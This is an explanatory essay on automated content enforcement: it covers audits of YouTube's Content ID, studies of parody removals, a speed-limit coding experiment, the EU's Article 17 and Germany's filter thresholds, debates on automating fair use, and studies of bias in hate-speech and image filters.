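An evaluator can test Content ID without relying on disputes by uploading videos whose correct treatment is already known. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the universities of Zurich and Lausanne did this with several thousand videos in *Out of Tune?* (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert). They posted the videos in private mode so that ordinary users could not find them. In *IPSC*, her notes on a conference of intellectual property scholars, Tushnet (2025) reports that Bechtold's talk about the study concentrated on music.

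Content ID flagged 45 percent of the videos that it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of those that it should have flagged. These are false positive and false negative rates in the strict sense, which cannot be calculated from YouTube's own figures. An overall error rate of 45 percent is very poor, since flagging half the videos at random would have produced an error rate of 50 percent.

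Content ID obviously does not flag videos at random, and Bechtold and colleagues describe the technology as advanced. The trouble is mostly in what people have put into it. A nearly perfect matching system flags whatever has a reference file, and it would produce these error rates if the database held files for 55 percent of the protected works in the test and 45 percent of the free ones. (A free work here is one that nobody can validly claim, for instance because its copyright has expired.)

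Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrongful flags to copyright trolls, people who claim works they do not own. A troll with access to Content ID can submit an old recording as his own and collect the income from every video that uses it. In 2021, US prosecutors indicted two men for allegedly posing as rightsholders and taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. Honest companies can also make wrongful claims through carelessness. One news channel submitted a broadcast that included NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then claimed the same footage on other channels, including NASA's own. If a talk show interviews a film's star, shows a clip and submits the whole episode, it can end up claiming the film's official upload.

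TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads (Updated)* describes a small test that Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, ran in 2018. He had posted a video with old recordings playing in the background, and within three minutes he received a claim for a 1962 performance of a piece by the baroque composer Biber. The performance was in the public domain in Germany. He then opened a second account, posted more recordings from before 1963, and received claims on Bartók, Schubert, Puccini, Wagner and Beethoven. He got most of the claims lifted by contesting them, but two remained. The videos stayed online throughout, but he lost the ability to release them under an open license, which had been the purpose of the project.

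Another cause the audit identified, which Kaiser's recordings also illustrate, is that Content ID does not account for differences between countries' copyright terms. A recording published in 1962 is no longer protected in Germany, but US law protects it until 2067. A claim on it could therefore be correct for a viewer in Chicago and wrong for one in Munich.

The missed videos have more to do with YouTube's access rules. YouTube reserves Content ID for film studios, distributors and others whose work people repost daily and who have expert staff to manage the claims. In 2025 only 7,626 rightsholders had access, and 4,454 used it. Millions of ordinary channels get a weaker tool that finds reposted videos, and everyone else can submit a web form. If an independent musician's distributor has not submitted her song, Content ID has no reference file to compare copies with. Bechtold and colleagues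 found that enforcement worked better for major labels' music than for independent labels', and they attribute the imbalances primarily to the access rules.

YouTube has a decent reason to restrict access to Content ID. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6 percent of the removal requests made through the public form to be likely false assertions of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. A false request on the form affects one video or a few, while a false reference file can affect thousands. Opening Content ID to everyone would probably reduce the share of protected videos it misses, which was 45 percent, but also let in more trolls. The current rules do not keep trolls out either, since the audit found that trolls were responsible for a great many wrongful flags.

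### How both sets of figures can be right

YouTube's figures imply that about one claim in 290 is wrong, but the audit found that Content ID flagged 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone. YouTube's rate is a share of all claims, while the audit's is a share of uploads of free works, which are probably a small minority of the videos that contain recorded music.

Take 1,000 uploads, of which 950 contain a protected recording and 50 contain a free one. If the audit's rates hold, Content ID flags 55 percent of the 950, or about 522, and those claims are right. It also flags 45 percent of the 50, or about 22, and those are wrong. There are about 545 claims in all, and

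22.5 / (522.5 + 22.5) ≈ 0.04,

so about 4 percent of claims are wrong. Someone who looks only at claims sees a system that is right 96 percent of the time. Someone who posts old public domain recordings, as Kaiser did, finds that nearly every second one draws a claim. And 427 or so protected recordings go unclaimed, which no count of disputes can reveal.

The 50 is a guess, and the share of wrong claims depends heavily on it:

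| Free works per 1,000 uploads | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share of claims that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 547 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 522 | 22 | 4% |
| 200 | 440 | 90 | 17% |
| 500 | 275 | 225 | 45% |

With 5 free works per 1,000 uploads, the wrong claims come to 0.4 percent, and YouTube's figure of 0.35 percent would mean that uploaders overturn nearly all of them. With 50, uploaders would overturn only about one wrong claim in twelve. Nobody outside YouTube seems to know which row is closest to the truth. Most people who put music in a video presumably choose something recent, which suggests that free works are few, but the site also hosts a lot of classical music, old film and government footage.

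The comparison is rough for other reasons too. YouTube counts claims, and a video can draw several. The researchers picked works whose status they could establish, and those may attract trolls more than the average upload does. Rightsholders also can't find a private video and claim it by hand, although manual claims are so rare that this can make little difference. But even an error rate far below 45 percent would matter to people who work with free material.

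By the audit's figures, Content ID both under-enforces and over-enforces, and it makes many more errors on the 950 in the example than on the 50. This complicates a common account of how filters have changed. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* says that platforms' recognition systems went from under-enforcing to over-enforcing because the companies fear lawsuits from copyright holders.

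### Why an undisputed claim may still be wrong

YouTube treats the rarity of disputes as a sign that the system works, and its data give this some support. In the second half of 2023, uploaders sent counter-notices against 7.5 percent of removals requested through the public web form but only 1.5 percent of those requested through a version for large companies. Losing a video hurts the uploader equally in either case, so uploaders probably objected more often to removals from the public form because more of those requests were bad. YouTube's reviewers also found plenty of abuse on the public form and essentially none on the companies' version.

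People also object more when they have more to lose. The companies' removals drew objections more than three times as often as Content ID claims did, though the senders in both cases are mostly large professional rightsholders. In more than 90 percent of Content ID claims in 2025, the rightsholder took the advertising income and left the video up. Someone who posts a wedding video and earns nothing from it has little reason to contest a claim on the music, whether or not the claim is valid.

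The EFF's interviews with people who make videos for a living also point to fear. The EFF describes how a dispute can lead to a removal request, which can lead to a strike. After several strikes, creators can lose a channel they cannot replace, because no other site has YouTube's audience. One music reviewer accepts every claim and forgoes most or all of the direct income from his videos because the alternative is months of fighting. Creators also told the EFF that YouTube sometimes takes far longer than the promised 30 days. These accounts come from people unhappy enough to talk to a campaign group, so they cannot show how often creators give in this way. But they concern reviews and commentary, the uploads for which a fair use defense is strongest.

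Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, similarly found that most of the social media creators they interviewed censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting it, partly because they felt unable to use the appeal process. YouTube's procedure encourages this by warning uploaders of a match before they publish and offering to let them edit the material out. If the critic cuts the chorus from her review after the warning, the record shows an undisputed claim, but there is no record if she leaves the chorus out from the start.

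*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analyzed 135 videos in which creators complained, often about copyright claims that ignored fair use. But the students playing uploaders in Fiala and Husovec's maze experiment objected to only a minority of removals, even though they risked losing no more than a few tokens.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first copyright transparency report 2021* (2022) takes a position between YouTube's and its critics'. It accepts that the dispute figures probably capture only some of the unjustified actions, but treats it as fact that hundreds of millions of uploads infringed copyright. That seems fair but incomplete. If there were ten times as many wrong claims as uploaders overturn, 96.5 percent of claims would still be right, in the sense that the video contains the claimant's work, but some 86 million a year would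 be wrong.

In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of the claims that rightsholders made by hand and 0.54 percent of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. It is hard to tell from these rates whether people are worse at this than the software, since people make manual claims on videos that the software has passed over. The software often passes over a video because the excerpt is very short, which also makes it more likely to be fair use.

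### Parodies and other removals

The audit tested whether Content ID could tell a protected work from a free one, not whether a use was fair. Such an audit would count a claim on the critic's review as a success, because the video contains a protected song. Testing fair use the same way would require several thousand clips of known legal status, and only courts can determine that status. Two studies of YouTube have instead looked at which videos disappear and what they have in common.

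Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), in *This Video is Unavailable*, followed music parodies, which US courts often find to be fair use. In January 2012 their team searched YouTube for parodies of 343 songs that had charted in Britain over the previous year and found 8,299. Human coders examined a random sample of 1,839 and recorded how harshly each mocked the original, how professional it looked, and whether it used the original recording or a new performance. The team then checked which videos were still up in January 2013 and again in December 2016.

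By the last check, 606 of the parodies, or 32.9 percent, had been removed because of copyright complaints. Another 145 were gone for other or unknown reasons; their uploaders had probably deleted them.

Erickson and Kretschmer estimated a hazard ratio for each feature to find out what separated these videos from those that stayed online. The ratio compares the risk that a video with the feature, if still online, will disappear in the next month with the risk for one without it, so 1 means no difference. In the model that included all the features, parodies that used the original recording had a ratio of 1.24, or about a quarter more risk. That estimate was quite uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from just above 1 to 1.52. Parodies of rock songs had a ratio of 0.56, and those of songs by American artists 0.72. Popular and well-produced parodies were also less likely to disappear.

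The features that matter most to a court had no clear effect in that model. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court distinguished a parody that comments on the original from a work that merely borrows it to get attention. About a third of the videos in the sample were labelled "parody" but had no discernible target. When Erickson and Kretschmer looked at this feature alone, such videos were about 40 percent more likely to disappear. Once they controlled for the copied recording, production quality and the other variables, the difference shrank to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The harshness of the mockery had no significant effect either, but very few videos were harsh, so this test was weak.

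This is roughly the pattern one would expect if software found the videos by their soundtracks and rightsholders then decided which to keep. A parodist who records a new version of the song gives the fingerprinting software less to match. Rightsholders also have a reason to tolerate a popular parody, because they can take its advertising income. Erickson and Kretschmer suggest this explanation and add that labels may be removing amateurish videos to protect an artist's image. Grosse Ruse-Khan, in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, describes a wider shift in automated enforcement from blocking users' material to monetizing it. Whether a parody stays up then depends on the owner's interest, and its maker may earn nothing from it even if it does.

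But the 32.9 percent is not an error rate, because no lawyer assessed whether each parody was lawful. The researchers also checked the videos from a British internet address, and the United Kingdom had no copyright exception for parody until October 2014. A video that was fair use in the United States could therefore have been infringing in Britain when it disappeared there. The researchers could not distinguish Content ID blocks from ordinary takedown notices. They also started with videos already online in January 2012, so they missed any that the system had blocked on upload.

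In *Algorithmic copyright enforcement on Youtube* (2019), Joanne Gray and Nicolas Suzor used a far larger sample but did not examine each video closely. Every ten seconds, their software requested from YouTube 50 videos that users had published about a minute earlier. Two weeks later, it checked whether each was still available and, if not, what reason YouTube gave. The paper reported that 508,406 of 59 million videos were unavailable because of a copyright claim. That is about 0.9 percent, although the paper gives 1.2. About 80,000 of them were blocked only in certain countries.

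Gray and Suzor (2020) studied 76.7 million YouTube videos. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort the videos by title and description, and identified about 13 million in four disputed categories: full films, sports, video game play, and tutorials on getting around copy protection. Across the whole dataset, the most common cause of removal was the uploader taking the video down, followed by account termination, Content ID blocks, and formal DMCA takedowns, which were the rarest.

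Removal rates were very high for films and sports and low for gameplay. A gameplay video can show an hour of copyrighted artwork, and its legal status is uncertain, but game publishers mostly allow these videos. When one was removed, the usual reason was a claim from the owner of music in it. So a player who talks over a whole game could lose the video because of a song on the soundtrack, since record labels enforce their rights more than game publishers do. Copyright Evidence's *Gray and Suzor (2020)*, a summary of the study, quotes the researchers as seeing "a potential lack of contextual sensitivity" in the system.

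Gray and Suzor did not judge whether any removal was correct, so "potential" is the right word. A good filter would produce a high rate for full films. Their data date from 2016 and 2017, and the two-week check missed later claims. They also counted only videos that had disappeared, so they could not distinguish a review whose income YouTube had redirected to a record label from one that nobody had claimed.

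## Writing a standard into code: German upload filters and a speed-limit experiment

Content ID matches soundtracks without checking for fair use. An obvious remedy is to write fair use into the software, though programmers had to decide a lot themselves even when they coded a speed limit, which is a much simpler law.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received the same speed readings, taken from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the same file of speed limits. Working alone, each had two weeks to write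 a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group received a detailed specification, checked by a lawyer and a computer scientist, and a spoken briefing on it.

According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Uehiro blog, an Oxford ethics blog, some programs issued no tickets for the roughly hour-long drive, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the variation in ticket counts but did not eliminate it.

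A few seconds of invented data show how careful programmers can disagree this much. Here are ten readings, one second apart, from a road with a limit of 45 miles per hour:

44, 46, 47, 46, 45, 46, 52, 53, 47, 44

| What the programmer decides | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| One ticket for each reading above 45 | 7 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above 45 | 2 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |
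| The same, with a tolerance of 10 mph | 0 |

All four programs compare the speeds with the limit correctly, but they differ on when one offense ends and the next begins. Lawmakers never had to settle that, because an officer with a radar gun usually takes one reading and stops the car. The programs also differ on how much speeding to tolerate. Officers commonly ignore the first 5 or 10 mph over the limit, and there is a fair reason to ignore some of it, because hills in the experiment pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

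*We Robot Conference* (Robohub, 2013) reports that after the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in an exemption for herself.

The experiment measured how much the programmers disagreed, not how often they were wrong, because no court had decided how many tickets the drive deserved. The programmers also had no legal training, so lawyers might have done better. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had legally trained people turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checking the code against formal conventions made their versions much more alike, but the participants still had trouble with interpretation. In an earlier paper by the same team, coders wrote differing code unless they had first agreed on key terms, according to *Grading Executable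 Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026).

Putting lawyers and programmers on the same team does not reliably help either. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues studied fifteen teams translating a bankruptcy statute into software. Six teams included legal experts, but even these mostly produced tools that gave wrong legal advice and applied the law too harshly, and the participants did not notice the errors.

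Code does much better where an authority has already supplied the answers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* notes that Mlang, a compiler for the French tax code, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Those tests gave the French programmers the reference judgments that the West Point students lacked. Interpreting the law still required choices, but an official with authority over tax law made them.

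Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, who ran the speed-limit experiment, argued two years later in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that software forces people to make every contextual decision in advance. Red-light cameras, for example, often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which someone must choose before the camera is used. They recommended that officials who automate one stage of enforcement, such as detecting violations, deliberately keep human judgment in another, such as deciding guilt. A drawback is that human judgment can also be biased, and they acknowledged that automation could reduce that bias by treating everyone alike.

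### What Article 17 demands of a filter

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive is harder to put into code than a speed limit. It makes platforms such as YouTube and Vimeo responsible for what their users upload, as Waiblinger and Pukas (2022) explain in *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law*. A platform without a license escapes liability only if it has made best efforts to get one and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. It must also remove infringing copies promptly when a rightsholder complains, and try to stop them from being uploaded again. A large site needs a filter to meet these conditions.

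The same article bars platforms and rightsholders from keeping lawful uploads offline, and requires that users be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. EU law has no general fair use doctrine, so an upload has to fit one of the listed exceptions, but these are open standards too. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deckmyn* (2014) that a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it, and express humor or mockery. The meaning of pastiche is even less settled. In 2023, Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice to define it, in a dispute over a two-second Kraftwerk sample that the parties had been litigating for more than twenty years.

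Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties. According to *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, the court agreed in its judgment of April 26, 2022 (case C-401/19) that the duties limit freedom of expression, but found the limitation justified because of the article's safeguards. The court interpreted those safeguards strictly. A filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. Member states also cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would first have to make its own legal assessment of whether the upload infringes copyright.

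The court noted that the law's wording favors users, since platforms owe rightsholders only their best efforts but must succeed in protecting lawful uploads. Taken literally, the second requirement would mean a false positive rate of zero, which no filter can achieve. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the advocate general who advised the court, had accepted that filters would make some mistakes, but thought that platforms should not use one that would wrongly block a significant share of lawful uploads. Neither he nor the court gave a number for the acceptable error rate.

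### Germany's thresholds

Germany put numbers into its act on platforms' copyright liability, which took effect on August 1, 2021, before the court's ruling. The act defines a class of uploads that are presumed lawful and that filters may not block automatically, so software does not have to recognize a parody. If somebody complains, people decide whether the upload is lawful.

The procedure starts when a filter finds an upload containing a work that its owner has asked the platform to block. The upload is presumed lawful if it contains less than half of that work (images may be used whole), combines the borrowed part with other content, and either makes only minor use of the work or has been flagged by the uploader as legally permitted.

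A use is minor if it takes no more than 15 seconds of a film or soundtrack, 160 characters of a text or 125 kilobytes of an image. It must also have no commercial purpose or earn only insignificant income, according to the Composer Alliance's translation of section 10. These limits came out of a political bargain. The justice ministry proposed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes in 2020, and the government lowered all three limits in its draft of February 2021, although the law on quotation had not become stricter in the meantime.

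If the use is longer than that, the platform has to tell the uploader about the owner's request, explain that the use needs legal permission, and let them flag it as permitted. When a filter finds a match only after the video is online, the video stays up for 48 hours even without a flag, which gives the uploader time to respond.

A presumably lawful upload goes online, and the platform informs the rightsholder, who can complain. The platform must then hear both sides and have an impartial person decide within a week. Until the decision, the upload normally stays online and the platform is not liable for it. Under the US procedure, by contrast, a critic's review stays offline for at least two weeks after a takedown, even if she objects immediately.

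An exception for urgent cases lets a rightsholder whom the platform trusts have an upload blocked during the complaint procedure. The rightsholder must declare, after a person has reviewed the upload, that the presumption is wrong and that the use seriously harms the work's commercial value. To discourage abuse, the act temporarily bars uploaders from flagging if they repeatedly flag infringing material as permitted, and rightsholders who repeatedly demand wrongful blocks can lose access to the blocking procedure.

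### Three uploads

Consider a 12-second clip from a new film, a 40-second parody of a song, and a critique of a photograph that shows the whole picture. Assume that a court would find the clip infringing and the other two lawful. Small changes in the facts alter what the German rules do with them:

| Upload | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film clip, posted alone | Filter may block it | None |
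| Film clip plus 3 seconds of the uploader laughing | Stays up without a flag | False negative |
| Parody with 40 seconds of a 200-second song, no flag | Filter may block it | False positive |
| The same parody, flagged | Stays up unless a complaint succeeds | None |
| Flagged parody with 40 seconds of a 75-second song | Filter may block it | False positive |
| Unpaid critique with the photograph at 90 kilobytes | Stays up without a flag | None |
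| The same critique with the photograph at 400 kilobytes, no flag | Filter may block it | False positive |

The film clip on its own gets no protection because it is not combined with anything. The act sets no minimum for the added material, however, so three seconds of laughter would probably be enough. The 15-second limit is also the same whichever seconds someone takes, although the twelve seconds that reveal the murderer may be worth much more to the studio than twelve from the middle of a car chase.

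The parody depends on the flag because it exceeds 15 seconds. Flagging is much easier than disputing a Content ID claim, since it takes a click and comes before the block rather than after it. But an uploader who doesn't know what parody means in law, or who is afraid of being wrong, may give up anyway. For the 75-second song, flagging doesn't help, because 40 seconds is more than half of it. The parodist can still complain, but her video is offline while she waits. The same condition is a problem for a critic discussing a haiku, who can hardly quote less than half of it, even though the whole poem is well under 160 characters.

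File size is the weakest of these proxies. The 90-kilobyte and 400-kilobyte versions show the same photograph with different compression, which does not affect whether the critique is a fair quotation.

The music critic with her 20 seconds of chorus has to flag her review, and she could truthfully call the clip a quotation. If she only played the chorus under her opening credits, she could falsely flag that video as a quotation too, and it would stay up until the label complained. The platform relies entirely on her word for what she used the song for. If she cut the chorus to 14 seconds and earned almost nothing from the videos, both would go online without a flag.

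These errors affect only the initial decision about an upload, and a person is supposed to correct them within a week of a complaint, so they are much less serious than they would be if the filter's decision were final. A week is still a long time for someone whose joke about yesterday's news was blocked, or for a studio whose film opened yesterday and was left online.

### What is known about the results

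There is little good evidence on how well Article 17 works. The directive set the European Commission's review for no earlier than June 7, 2026, and court cases have not supplied the missing evidence. In an early ruling under the German act, in February 2024, a Munich court found against TikTok because it had not negotiated seriously for a film license, a reason unrelated to the 15-second limit or the flag. It is uncertain how much the act changed in practice, as the title of *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* suggests. The act gives academic researchers a right to data on how platforms detect and block uploads, which could show how many people flag their videos and how often those flags are correct.

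Bechtold and colleagues' audit of Content ID is relevant to the Court of Justice's test, though they did not set out to apply it. YouTube's filter flagged 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone. If it had blocked all of those videos, one could hardly say that it adequately distinguished lawful from unlawful uploads. But the audit did not test parodies or quotations.

Content ID also redirects advertising income far more often than it blocks videos. Article 17 and the German presumption are mainly about keeping lawful uploads available, so a platform could argue that it complies when it leaves a parody up but gives the income to the record label. Grosse Ruse-Khan criticizes this kind of outcome because platforms and rightsholders both profit from monetizing users' videos, and Content ID has no built-in enforcement of users' rights. A platform can also leave a video up but show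 it to fewer people. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann 2026) discusses how this practice, called shadow banning, is used against uploads that are unauthorized but lawful. Uploaders who never learn that this has happened won't know to flag the upload or complain.

### Should fair use be automated?

Germany avoided having software judge whether a use is lawful, but the law professor Niva Elkin-Koren thinks software should attempt it. In *Fair Use by Design* (2017), she argued that fair use can no longer restrain copyright owners if they enforce their rights automatically while users have to defend theirs one lawsuit at a time. Each improvement in matching then shifts the balance further towards owners without any change in the law. She proposed building fair use into the enforcement systems. A program could learn patterns from past rulings, clear uploads that are very likely fair, and leave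 difficult ones to people. In *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?* (2020), Peter Yu reviewed why lawmakers and scholars had doubted that this could work, then also argued for more automation on users' behalf.

In *Algorithmic Fair Use* (2019), Dan Burk warned that such a program would change the doctrine it was supposed to apply. Its designers would have to make choices that the law leaves open, much as the West Point students did, and users would then get used to the program's version of the doctrine. If a filter clears clips of up to 15 seconds, reviewers will cut their clips to 14. After some years, a judge who asks how much of a song reviewers normally play will find that it is 14 seconds, and a reviewer who needs 25 will seem to have taken too much.

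Something similar has happened without software. In 1976, American publishers, authors and educators agreed on guidelines for classroom copying, which allow a teacher to copy up to 1,000 words or 10 percent of a longer prose work, whichever is less. Under the guidelines, these amounts are the minimum that fair use protects. Kenneth Crews, a copyright scholar, showed in 2001 how universities and some courts had come to treat them as the maximum. This supports Burk's prediction. A filter would probably have a stronger effect, because a teacher can ignore a guideline.

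But users also adapt to filters that have no fair use component. Creators already cut songs out of their reviews after a Content ID warning, and when a filter matches any recognizable excerpt, they learn that the permitted amount is close to zero. Elkin-Koren's program would leave users with less fair use than a careful judge would, but it might well leave them with more than Content ID does. Burk's argument therefore supports keeping people in charge of the final decision, and not calling the program's output "fair use," more than it supports leaving fair use out of filters.

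Elkin-Koren's proposal has a more practical problem, which is a shortage of court rulings to train on. Sag had fewer than 300 cases for his predictions, and a dispute over a wedding video or a 30-second joke rarely produces a ruling. If the program worked well, even fewer disputes would reach a court, and its designers would have fewer new rulings to train it on as music and video changed.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett went much further than Elkin-Koren. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predicted that machines would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a general objective, such as safe roads without needless delay, and a machine would turn it into what they call microdirectives, precise instructions for one person in one situation. A driver's dashboard might show a limit of 41 mph, calculated for the road, the rain and her experience,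 then show a different limit a minute later. She would know exactly what the law required, as she would with a rule, while lawmakers would keep the flexibility of a standard. Similarly, a critic uploading her review might learn that she can lawfully use 20 seconds of the chorus but not 26.

This would remove the trade-off in timing that Kaplow described, but it would also give the machine's operator enormous power. *AI and Microdirectives*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a hypothetical system so complex that nobody can explain its instructions, yet prosecutors use a person's failure to follow them as evidence.

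Even a perfect predictor would need somebody to define the objective. To calculate 41 mph, a machine needs a figure for how many minutes of delay are worth one fewer injury, and no speed-limit statute contains one. For fair use, the objective is in dispute. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether competition from large numbers of machine-written books counts as market harm. A machine could learn to predict how each of them would rule, but the predictions would not determine which judge it should follow.

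## Filters for hate speech and extremist content

Platforms also use software to enforce their own policies on hate speech and extremism. Most of these policies are open standards, because the same words or pictures can be an attack in one post and a complaint about the attack in another. A reader can usually tell the difference from who is speaking and to whom, but a filter often has only the words or the picture.

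### Classifiers and image banks

In *Do You See What I See?*, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) distinguish predictive models, which classify new material, from matching models, which detect copies of known material.

A speech classifier predicts how people would label a post. Its developers collect thousands of posts and pay people to label each one, for example as hateful or not hateful. The classifier turns the words of a post into numbers, multiplies them by weights, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. In training, a program compares each score with the label and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. Unlike some newer moderation models, this kind of classifier receives no definition of hate speech. It learns whatever patterns in the words best reproduce the labels.

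Suppose that 1,000 training posts contain a certain slur, and that 950 are hateful while 50 quote the slur to object to it. A classifier that looks only for the slur labels 95 percent of these posts correctly. To get the rest right, it would have to learn to recognize such quotation from 50 examples, and its overall score would hardly improve if it did. A classifier can therefore do well on the training data by treating the slur as a proxy for hate, yet wrongly flag posts by people who campaign against slurs.

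An image bank is a matching model that works much like Content ID. It holds a fingerprint, or hash, of each prohibited picture. If the hash is cryptographic, changing the shade of a single pixel prevents a match. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, so they suit moderation better. Companies also share their hashes. CDT (2022), a digital rights group, notes that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, takes part in a shared database run by an industry counterterrorism forum and probably also keeps its own banks.

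A hash represents what a picture looks like, so it is the same whether a recruiter for an armed group or a reporter posts the picture.

### Quoted slurs, reclaimed words and dialect

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who calls a neighbor a slur uses the word, while someone who reports the insult by quoting the slur only mentions it. Staff at organizations that monitor online hate have long complained that filters miss this difference. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) cites one who said that posts quoting someone to call them out get "picked up by the system."

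Röttger and colleagues turned such complaints into a test. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 3,728 short sentences covering 29 functions, 18 of them kinds of hate and 11 of them harmless sentences that resemble hate. Five trained annotators judged each sentence, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended answer. They then tested four systems. Two were versions of the language model BERT, which they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. Here is how often each system was right on some of the tests:

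| Kind of sentence | Hateful? | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hatred ("I hate immigrants") | Yes | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Yes | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | No | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | No | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |

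SiftNinja's high scores on quoted and negated hate mean little, because it let through nearly everything, including 92 percent of the plain statements of hatred. Perspective had the best overall score, but it flagged 72 percent of the reclaimed slurs and only 66 percent of the hateful ones. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often affectionately. Raising Perspective's threshold would not have fixed this, because it would have let through more hateful slurs along with the reclaimed ones.

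Disagreement among judges is unlikely to explain these errors, since the annotators agreed almost perfectly. Röttger and colleagues left out humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. But they made the harmless sentences difficult on purpose, so Perspective's overall false positive rate of 52 percent on them doesn't show how often it would flag ordinary harmless posts.

Classifiers have also wrongly rated dialect as abusive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday," which means the same in African American English, a score of 95 percent.

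Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets, with 24,783 and 99,996 items. They used another program to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was written in African American English or in a dialect more common among white Americans. Among tweets that the annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier wrongly labelled 46 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in the other dialect. The second classifier wrongly labelled tweets as abusive at rates of 26 percent for African American English and 4.5 percent for the other dialect.

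The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on African American English, labeling 94 percent of tweets correctly, compared with 87.5 percent for white-aligned English. The collection's makers had found tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and annotators had labeled most of the results offensive, especially those in African American English. A classifier that labels tweets offensive too readily scores well on such a collection. A company comparing only the two accuracy figures would have concluded that its filter treated black users slightly better.

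Some of the bias was already in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect each tweet seemed to be in. Workers who weren't told the dialect said that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33 percent among workers who were told and 30 percent among those also asked to consider the author's likely race. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, since three quarters of the workers were white and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original annotators were too harsh, the 46 percent is probably an underestimate, because some of the flags counted as correct were also mistakes.

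### Breast cancer, war footage and a cartoon

Image filters make the same kind of mistake when a picture's purpose decides whether it is allowed. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms for an awareness campaign. Some showed nipples, and Meta's software removed the post as nudity. Meta's policy had an exception for breast cancer awareness, and Portuguese text on the image made its purpose clear, but the software did not take this into account.

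The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts, overturned the removal in January 2021, after Meta had already restored the post. The filter had correctly detected nipples in the picture, but the picture did not break the policy. The Board recommended that Meta improve its detection of text laid over images and continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. It recalled the audit recommendation in *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a later case about similar material. Meta has since improved its detection of such text, and thousands of posts that its software would have deleted have gone to human reviewers instead.

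Wrongful removals of war footage can destroy evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on social media videos that appeared to show him carrying out or ordering executions. That summer, YouTube introduced new software to find extremist videos, and thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria disappeared. A clip of an execution looks the same on a militia's channel as on an investigator's, but the policy allows only the second. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that 11 percent of the social media items it had cited in its reports as evidence of abuses were no longer online. Platforms had wrongly removed at most that share, because some uploaders delete their own videos and some of the removals may have been within policy.

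In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), an image bank repeated a human mistake. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that altered the national police crest to show three officers beating someone on the ground. Reviewers later added the image by mistake to a bank meant for images linked to criminal organizations. Two reviewers have to agree on each entry in this type of bank, but that safeguard failed. In January 2022, the bank matched the post, which only three people had viewed, and Meta removed it.

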